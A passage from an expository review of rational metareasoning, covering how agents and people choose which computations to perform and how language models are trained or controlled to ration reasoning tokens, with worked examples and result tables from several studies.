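A score of 64% over 1,000 games is very unlikely to be luck, but UCT wasn't Pachi's strongest engine, and Hay and colleagues chose the threshold by trying several. They also gave the players equal numbers of simulations, not equal time, so the result doesn't account for any extra time the modified program needed to decide what to simulate. Programs that use neural networks have since become far stronger than either version, and the match is now mainly of historical interest.

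### Learning the estimate

*Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) reports that one founder of rational metareasoning eventually abandoned the approach because finding optimal strategies takes so much computation. One alternative is to practise on many similar decisions beforehand, and so learn to estimate a computation's value with little effort.

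*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) estimates the value of a computation with a method called *Bayesian metalevel policy search*. The method relies on the gain from computing optimally lying between the myopic value of the next step and the value of perfect information. It takes a weighted average of the myopic value, the value of perfect information about everything, and the value of perfect information about only the matters that the computation bears on. It then subtracts the penalty for one computation, multiplied by a fourth weight to account for the penalties of later computations.

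After three successes and one failure, for example, the myopic value is 0 and perfect information is worth 0.021. If a fifth of the weight is on perfect information, the weighted average is about 0.004. At 0.001 per trial, the agent continues if the fourth weight is below about 4. To find good weights, a search program tries different settings on thousands of simulated decisions and keeps the settings with the highest average payoff.

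Callaway and colleagues first tried this on a problem about when to stop, in which the agent had to predict one of two outcomes and could first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence. The learned policy scored at most 5.2% less than the optimal one. When the penalty was low enough to make more than one piece of evidence worthwhile, it scored 20% more than the myopic policy on average. When they fitted the formula directly to the exact values, most of the weight fell on the value of perfect information at a low penalty, and all of it fell on the myopic value at a high penalty. The latter makes sense because an agent that will compute only once is right to assume that its next computation is its last.

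The other two tasks also required the agent to choose what to compute. In one, the agent chose between two to five options with unknown success rates. In the other, it planned a route through a branching tree in which every location held a hidden reward of 1 or −1, and it could pay to reveal any of them. The scores are averages after subtracting the penalties for computing:

| Policy | Choosing an option | Planning a route (per step) |
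|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.660 | not calculated for all trees |
| Learned | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Myopic | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Compute as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The blinkered policy did slightly better than the learned one in the first task. Callaway and colleagues had to adapt it for routes, because one location can affect the value of several routes. A deep neural network trained on the first task without their formula scored only 0.58 after more than 200,000 practice decisions. The learned policy needed less than a fifth as many, so the quantities in the formula probably account for much of its success.

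The optimal policy could be calculated only for the two smallest sizes of tree, where the learned policy reached 98.4% of the best possible score. A tree with 15 locations has about 14 million possible states of knowledge, because each location's reward can be unknown, good or bad. The next size up, with 31 locations, has about 600 trillion.

A learned estimate can also fail to measure whether a computation affects the choice of action. *DeepJEPA* (2026) describes a system that predicts the results of possible actions and can refine each prediction up to four times. The paper defines the value of another refinement by its effect on the task, much as Russell and Wefald did. But the component that decides whether to continue learns from how much each refinement reduced the prediction error. It therefore counts a refinement as useful if it makes a prediction more accurate, even when it doesn't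 affect the choice of action.

### Counting the time spent choosing

Callaway and colleagues also ran a test in which choosing a computation took time away from computing. An emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado, and can run one weather simulation at a time. Each city starts with a 10% chance of damage that would justify evacuation. Evacuating a city has a utility of −1, and failing to evacuate one that needed it has a utility of −20.

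Without more information, the manager should evacuate every city. One reassuring simulation would lower a city's estimated risk to 5%, at which evacuating and staying are equally good. A first simulation therefore has no myopic value for any city. A second reassuring result would lower the risk to 3.3%, and not evacuating would then save a third of a unit on average. The chance of two reassuring results is 86%, so running both simulations is worth about 0.29 units.

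The learned policy took one to three milliseconds to choose a simulation, but Callaway and colleagues allowed 3.6 seconds to be safe. If each simulation takes 15 minutes, this allowance reduces the number the manager can run in 24 hours from 96 to 95. The policy led to better evacuation decisions than spreading the simulations evenly over the cities, for every simulation length they tried, from 15 minutes to 16 hours. The gain was greater with 30 cities than with 10.

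Spreading computation evenly is an easy rule to beat, and the figures leave out the time spent learning the weights. That time matters less if the manager uses the same weights for many storms. The method succeeds mainly because a simulation takes much longer than choosing which one to run. If each computation took only three thousandths of a second and choosing it took equally long, only half as many computations would fit in the same time. A chess program that examines millions of positions per second doesn't have time for a calculation like this for each position, though it might for each large block of them.

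### How people choose what to consider

People also have to decide what to think about without solving a metalevel problem exactly. Psychologists have compared their choices with the optimal ones using a game that makes planning visible. Participants guide a cartoon spider through a web, trying to collect as many points as possible in three moves. Each location holds −10, −5, 5 or 10 points, hidden until the participant clicks on it, and each click causes a three-second delay. The game is small enough for a computer to work out, for any given penalty per click, which click is best at each moment and when to stop clicking.

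In the first experiment, 95 participants averaged 0.9 points less per round than the best possible policy with the same number of clicks, and 4.9 points more than random clicking. They mostly explored whichever path looked best so far, as the optimal policy does in that web. When the researchers put the largest rewards and losses at the start or the end of each path, participants adapted the order of their search. A myopic model predicted their clicks poorly.

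Participants fell short of the optimum in two main ways. An optimal planner decides when to stop mostly by how far the best path leads the second best, but participants gave this lead too little weight. They also preferred to work forward from the start, even when they could click anywhere. In a web where all locations had the same range of rewards, 92% of their clicks followed this order, compared with 75% for the optimal policy. This habit did little harm there, and participants partly gave it up when the largest rewards were at the end.

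Chen and colleagues looked for similar patterns in eye movements, and trained a small neural network to choose its own computations in the same tasks. The network was given no ready-made estimates like those in Callaway and colleagues' formula. When people chose among three snacks, they soon stopped looking at the worst one, and the network learned to do the same. In a planning task with a 15-second limit, both people and the network attended more to paths that had been good so far. Only people went back to the previous location more often than chance, perhaps because they had to retrace their steps. Chen and colleagues required the network to plan forward, so it did not learn that part of the resemblance.

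Most of this evidence comes from small problems. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* points out that earlier planning studies mostly used tasks small enough for a person to search completely, often with only two steps. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* uses a large set of real games, and a chess engine to estimate how much thinking would help in each position. Players thought longer when thinking would help more, and they also took account of the time it used. But thinking time doesn't show which lines of play they considered, so this is evidence about when players stop thinking, not about how they choose what to compute.

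### Problems that come without a model

In all the simulated tasks, the agent knows what its computations can reveal and how likely each result is. Callaway and colleagues list this as a limitation, since their method assumes an exact model of the agent's computations. The participants in the spider game also knew the possible rewards and had practised with immediate feedback. A mathematician deciding which lemma to try next has no such model. Even an agent with a good model may need a further approximation, because the time needed to calculate the exact value of perfect information grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities.

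A wrong model can undo the benefit of a careful calculation. If the tornado simulations all share a mistake about the storm's path, two reassuring results for a city are much weaker evidence than the manager thinks, and the policy moves on to other cities too soon. None of the experiments tests how much accuracy a policy loses when its model is wrong in this way.

The simulated tasks also assume that a computation takes time but can't make the decision worse. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) reports that this assumption fails for agents built on language models, where extra computation can have negative value. Callaway and colleagues' formula averages three quantities that are never below zero, so it would treat a harmful computation as, at worst, a waste of time.

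## Whether language models learn to ration their reasoning

Researchers can use language models to test whether training can teach an agent to choose its computations well. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each token it writes takes computing time, and it can stop reasoning at almost any point. Developers usually train these models by rewarding correct final answers, and some researchers now also reward shorter reasoning.

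Rationing involves at least three abilities: stopping in time on a single question, dividing a limited budget among several, and choosing what kind of work to do next, such as checking an argument or starting a new one. Most studies test only one of these.

### A reward based on the value of computation

De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, built the value of computation into a training reward. For a question *x* with correct answer *y*, a chain of reasoning *z* earns

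log *π*(*y* | *x*, *z*) − log *π*(*y* | *x*) − *γ* log *l*(*z*).

Here *π* is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, with or without the chain, and *l*(*z*) is the length of the chain in tokens. The number *γ*, set to 0.1, determines how heavily length counts.

Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 if it answers at once. Using natural logarithms, a 100-token chain that raises this to 0.9 scores 1.04. A 200-token chain that raises it to 0.95 scores slightly less, at 1.03.

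In each round of training, the model writes four chains for every question in a sample. When a chain leads to a wrong answer, the model tries again with the correct answer as a hint. A program discards the chains that still fail, scores the others, and keeps the best one for each question. De Sabbata and colleagues then train the original model on the selected chains, use the trained model to write the next round's chains, and repeat with more questions.

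The baseline for the method was STaR, a similar training loop that keeps reasoning chains if they are correct, regardless of length. The questions covered school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.

| Model | Accuracy, STaR | Accuracy, new reward | Tokens, STaR | Tokens, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 63.2% | 64.7% | 157 | 123 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.9% | 64.4% | 120 | 96 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.1% | 60.5% | 157 | 114 |

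Models trained with the reward used 20–27% fewer tokens than models trained with STaR, and 36–37% fewer than models prompted with worked examples. The differences in accuracy from STaR are within the margin of error. The models also learned to adjust the length of their reasoning to the difficulty of the question. After training, Mistral-7B used 32 tokens on easy questions, defined as those Phi-2 could answer without reasoning, and 125 on hard ones. The STaR version used 98 and 149.

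This is evidence of learning when to stop within a question, but the reward differs from the value of computation in two ways. First, the term for answering at once is the same for all four chains, so it doesn't affect which one training keeps. The loop therefore favours short, successful chains without directly testing whether any of them was better than answering at once. Second, like the rule of maximizing information gain, the reward favours greater confidence even when it doesn't change the answer. A chain of 100 tokens that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 scores higher than one of 20 tokens that gives it 0.6.

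### Stopping on one question

One can also measure the value of further reasoning directly. In *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning*, Chu, Kong and colleagues (2026) paused two small models every 256 tokens as they worked on mathematics problems. At each pause, they recorded the answer the model would give if it stopped there and the answers it gave after four separate 256-token continuations. The average improvement estimates the myopic value of continuing.

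A continuation corrected a wrong answer from Qwen3-8B 26.6% of the time and made a correct one wrong 1.4% of the time. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the rates were 18.9% and 1.9%. If these average rates applied in every case and there were no penalty for using tokens, Qwen3-8B should continue whenever its answer had more than a 5% chance of being wrong, and the DeepSeek model whenever the chance was above 9%. Any such penalty would raise these thresholds.

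So more reasoning can do harm, but seldom does in these models. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for models with up to 8 billion parameters, and finds that the losses come from a few problems. Earlier studies had reported that accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. According to the paper, this is largely because the set of chains still running changes with length, since a model that is still reasoning after thousands of tokens is probably working on a hard problem.

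Reasoning for too long seems to be the more common failure. In an experiment from *VERS* (2026), a model's answer typically settled after about 540 tokens, but the model then produced another 2,388 on average. Making it answer as soon as its answer settled lowered accuracy from 53.2% to 49.4%, so some of the extra reasoning was useful. But when researchers steered the model by editing explanations of its internal activity, it used only 588 extra tokens and scored 53.0%. About three quarters of the extra reasoning was therefore unnecessary.

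*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that the length of a model's reasoning affected accuracy mainly on questions that the model solved some of the time. Length made little difference on questions that were easy for the model or too hard for it, so a good stopping rule would use little reasoning on both of these kinds of question. A fixed penalty per token can't achieve this by itself, because it pushes the model to be equally brief on easy and hard questions, as *Learning When to Think* (2026) points out.

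*MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reasoning model unchanged and trains a separate controller with 4 billion parameters. The reasoning model pauses at the ends of paragraphs, and the controller reads the work so far and picks one of four actions. The controller can let the model continue or instruct it to be more concise, skip to the necessary steps, or finish.

The controller learns from complete attempts. A wrong answer earns −1, however long it took. A correct answer earns 1 plus half of

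(*L*<sub>max</sub> − *L*)/(*L*<sub>max</sub> − *L*<sub>min</sub>),

where *L* is the attempt's length, and *L*<sub>max</sub> and *L*<sub>min</sub> are the lengths of the longest and shortest correct attempts at the same question. If three correct attempts take 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, they earn 1.5, 1.25 and 1. No saving in tokens can make up for a wrong answer.

Wen and colleagues trained the controller with one reasoning model and used it with others. The table shows averages over four mathematics and science benchmarks, three of which are the same for all models.

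| Reasoning model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with controller | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (used in training) | 53.3% | 59.0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.3% | 62.1% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 70.5% | 50% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | 74.1% | 54% |

The token savings are large and consistent, but the gains in accuracy are less certain, partly because one benchmark has only 30 problems. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the controller told the model to finish in 15% of its decisions on the easiest problems and 5% on the hardest. On the hardest problems, it let the model continue in fewer than 1% of its decisions before training and 77% afterwards, which means much of what it learned was when not to intervene.

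An agent that acts in several steps must decide when to stop reasoning before each action. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, trained a stopping rule for simulated shopping and science tasks. Agents using the rule succeeded more often than they did with most fixed budgets, and used fewer tokens than with full reasoning. But Oh and Lee trained the rule to stop once the agent's action matches the one it would take after full reasoning, even if that action is a mistake.

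### Dividing a budget among questions

A model can stop well on separate questions without comparing them. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well models compare questions, using exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. The model sees all the questions and their point values at once, and has one budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam. It can take the questions in any order, skip some, and return to others. Fan and colleagues tested two versions of DeepSeek-V4 and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

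They estimated how much reasoning each question received and compared this with three factors: the question's place in the exam, its difficulty and its points. A correlation of 1 would mean that the amount of reasoning rose exactly in step with that factor, and 0 would mean no such relation.

| Questions in exam | Correlation of spending with position | With difficulty | With points |
|---|---|---|---|
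| 5 | −0.17 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −0.38 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 20 | −0.48 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and spent more tokens on the early ones. They spent somewhat more on hard questions, but this tendency weakened as the exams grew longer and the budget tighter. Fan and colleagues infer that the models don't set aside extra tokens for hard questions in advance, but keep going once they are stuck on one. The number of points a question was worth had almost no effect on how much they spent on it. In exams with 20 questions, the open models did substantial work on only 40% of the questions, and the faster version of DeepSeek-V4 on 23%.

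The best way to divide tokens among questions can be hard to find exactly, but a simple rule is to start with the questions that offer the most points per token. To see whether models did anything similar, Fan and colleagues gave each model every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens, and recorded whether it succeeded and how many tokens it used. In exams with ten questions, the questions a model worked on overlapped with its best-value questions no more than expected by chance. The models spent about a third of their reasoning on questions that the same model had failed even with the large budget.

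The two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower when the hardest questions came first and were worth the fewest points than when the same exams began with the easiest. Telling models to plan how much to reason raised the share of questions that the open models worked on in the longest exams from 40% to 54%. But it didn't lead them to favour questions worth more points, and the correlation with points fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

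With five questions, the seven models scored 2.6 points higher on average when they divided the budget themselves than when each question got an equal share. With 20 questions, all seven did worse when they divided it themselves, by 5 points on average. Part of this difference may come from the distraction of having many questions in one prompt, since the models with equal shares saw only one at a time.

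The prompt also states the total budget without giving a running count of the tokens used, which could explain why models run out before the later questions. The missing count doesn't explain why they ignored the points printed beside each question. Results might differ for stronger models or models trained on such exams.

Other researchers study parts of this problem separately. *TRIAGE* (2026) requires a model to commit to a plan for a shared budget before it attempts any task, which separates planning from the difficulty of tracking the budget while solving. *PORA* (2026) trains a controller to divide reasoning among the steps of an interactive task. It compares a larger and a smaller allowance for one step, starting from the same situation and using the same policy for all later steps. The comparison therefore includes effects on later steps that a myopic estimate would miss.

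### Choosing the kind of work

A model can use the right number of tokens but the wrong method. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave models a puzzle that can be solved by two natural methods. The model sees records of several trials and must find which two of 3 to 16 variables determine the outcome. It can test each pair of variables against all the trials, or go through the trials and eliminate the pairs that each one rules out.

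The models mostly tested pairs one by one when there were three variables, and so only three pairs, but shifted towards eliminating pairs when there were 16 variables and 120 pairs. They shifted less when the outcome depended on whether the two variables differed, because a single trial then rules out fewer pairs. Their reasoning also grew longer with more variables and more trials. Hu and colleagues conclude that sensible use of resources can emerge without a reward for saving tokens.

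The change of method supports this conclusion better than the change in length. A larger puzzle takes more steps by either method, so we would expect longer reasoning even from a model that did not estimate the value of each step. The change of method suggests that the models are somewhat sensitive to the task's structure, but showing that they chose well would require making the same model use each method and comparing its token use and accuracy.

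Longer tasks offer many more choices. Someone with a promising proof that rests on an unverified lemma can try to prove the lemma, ask for a check of the argument, or abandon the approach. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, gave such choices to a controller that is separate from the "workers", the model calls or coding agents that do the task itself. The controller repeats four stages:

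1. It updates a short summary of what the work so far has established.
2. It proposes several things to do next, without being told the remaining budget.
3. It judges which proposal is most worthwhile, given the remaining budget.
4. It writes instructions for one or more workers and chooses which earlier results they will see, or it stops and submits an answer.

The comparison system used the same workers but chose each action in a single step from the full history of the run. Both systems could make up to 100 model calls per problem, or 1,200 for ProgramBench, including the controller's own calls. Each cell gives the comparison system's score, then the separate controller's.

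| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO ProofBench-Advanced (30 olympiad-style proofs) | 82.7, 91.3 | 93.3, 94.6 | 78.0, 80.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (120 visual puzzles) | 77.5, 84.2 | 75.8, 79.2 | 77.5, 80.0 |
| LongCoT-mini (507 long reasoning problems) | 53.5, 62.7 | 64.7, 65.1 | 65.3, 66.5 |
| ProgramBench (rebuilding 200 programs) | 46.9, 48.7 | 63.7, 71.5 | 65.3, 67.2 |

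The separate controller scored higher in all 12 comparisons, though some of the differences are too small to mean much individually. Part of the gain may come from making more calls. With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, the comparison system stopped after using about 18% of its allowed calls, while the separate controller used most of its allowance. But making more calls doesn't guarantee much improvement. With Opus 4.8, the comparison system's score rose only from 62.7 to 65.3 as its allowance grew and its calls increased from 376 to 768.

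The controller also uses up calls, so it has to improve results enough to make up for them. With an allowance of 400 calls on ProgramBench, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6 with the separate controller and 62.7 without it. On chess problems, the model did worse with the controller even at the larger allowance, apparently because extra checking led it to change answers that were already correct.

Dahal and colleagues prompted the controller but didn't train it for this role. Their results show that current models can choose useful work when a program makes them consider the choice separately, but not that ordinary training teaches them to do so unprompted. They also changed the stages, the summary and the access to memory at once, so their results don't show which of these changes helps.

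### Whether accuracy or calibration predicts good choices

Being good at solving problems doesn't seem to make a model good at rationing its reasoning. Wen and colleagues tried several large general-purpose models in place of their small trained controller. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 76.4% on the 500 mathematics problems with GPT-5.6-Luna as its controller, 85.2% with no controller, and 88.0% with the trained one. GPT-5.6-Luna often cut reasoning short on hard problems that needed it. In the exams of Fan and colleagues, the two DeepSeek-V4 models were the strongest solvers but lost the most when the hard, low-value questions came first.

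Calibration is more relevant, because a reliable estimate that an answer is probably right gives a model a reason to stop. But the value of more reasoning also depends on how likely it is to fix a wrong answer or spoil a correct one. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has 50% confidence in each of two answers, and another block of reasoning would spoil either one 1% of the time if it is correct. If the block would fix the first answer 40% of the time when it is wrong, and the second only 2% of the time, it raises expected accuracy by 19.5 percentage points for the first and half a point for the second.

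Chu and colleagues tested how much this distinction matters when a program divides a token budget among 372 problems. Compared with giving every problem equal turns, a rule based mainly on whether the current answer was wrong improved accuracy, averaged over the course of the budget, by 1.8% for Qwen3-8B and 1.6% for the DeepSeek model. Rules that also predicted which errors were fixable added no reliable gain for Qwen3-8B and at most 0.7% for the DeepSeek model.

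One reason may be that the rules looked only one step ahead. With perfect knowledge of how each continuation would turn out, a rule that always took the best next step averaged 0.82 on small groups of Qwen3-8B's problems, while the best plan over many steps averaged 0.90. Signals can also use more computation than they save. Agreement among four parallel attempts is evidence about whether an answer is right, but the program has to run all four. Counting that computation lowered the DeepSeek model's average from 0.82 to 0.67, with the order of work unchanged.

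A model can also make useful estimates of its own confidence and fail to use them. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and Wang (2026) report that models can often estimate their chance of success before and after trying a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved substantially when an outside program used these estimates to decide whether to accept an answer, try again or combine several attempts.

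In the proof task of Dahal and colleagues, the confidence of Gemini 3.1 Pro's workers favoured a correct proof over an incorrect one 55% of the time, hardly better than chance, while the controller's verdict did so 88% of the time. Even so, on some benchmarks the controller was no better than the comparison system at picking a correct answer from the final candidates.

### What a token costs and what an answer is worth

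All of these results depend on how the researchers weigh computation in the reward. Under the reward used by De Sabbata and colleagues, doubling a reasoning chain from 50 to 100 tokens lowers the reward as much as doubling it from 500 to 1,000. Under the one used by Wen and colleagues, the shorter of two correct attempts gets the full bonus whether it saves 100 tokens (900 instead of 1,000) or 10,000 (2,000 instead of 12,000). When Wen and colleagues doubled the bonus for brevity, accuracy on the 500 mathematics problems fell to 82.0%, below that of the model with no controller.

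Token counts track monetary cost fairly closely. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) finds that reasoning tokens typically make up about 95% of the cost of running a reasoning model on benchmarks. Token counts are a worse measure of delay, since four workers running in parallel can use four times as many tokens as one in about the same time. Zhang adds that on shared machines, speeding up one person's answer can slow down someone else's, and proposes giving credit only for the quality of answers that arrive by the deadline.

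Users have only limited control over the trade-off. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that the setting meant to adjust how much a model reasons hardly changed the length of its reasoning on arithmetic. The paper concludes that the setting works more like an upper limit, and that training largely determines how a model distributes its reasoning across questions.

The value of an answer varies even less in these tests. Most benchmarks give the same credit for every correct answer, so a model can score well without adjusting its reasoning to the stakes. The exams of Fan and colleagues are an exception. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further by varying the resources a computation uses and the benefit it brings while keeping the evidence the same.

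In their task, an agent predicts a series of labels with a simple rule, and some of the labels don't fit. The agent can give up part of its score to consider a richer set of rules, which will improve its later predictions if the simple rule is wrong. Suppose the richer set would add 0.3 points per round, and considering it deducts 4 points. Given the same evidence about the rule, the agent should consider the richer set if 30 rounds remain, because it would gain 9 points before the deduction, but not if only 5 remain, because it would gain 1.5.

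Small networks that Li and colleagues trained on this task learned from the payoffs alone to make roughly correct decisions about whether to pay, but ready-made language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did not. As the misfits accumulated, the language models' predictions shifted towards the richer rule, but their decisions stayed the same. When the prompt stated their gain per round, they responded to it but took little account of the price or the number of rounds, unless they reasoned at length first. Three models that did so weighed the gain, price and number of rounds in roughly the right proportions. When the prompt left out the gain, only one of the three finished its reasoning, and it still couldn't work out the computation's value from the evidence.
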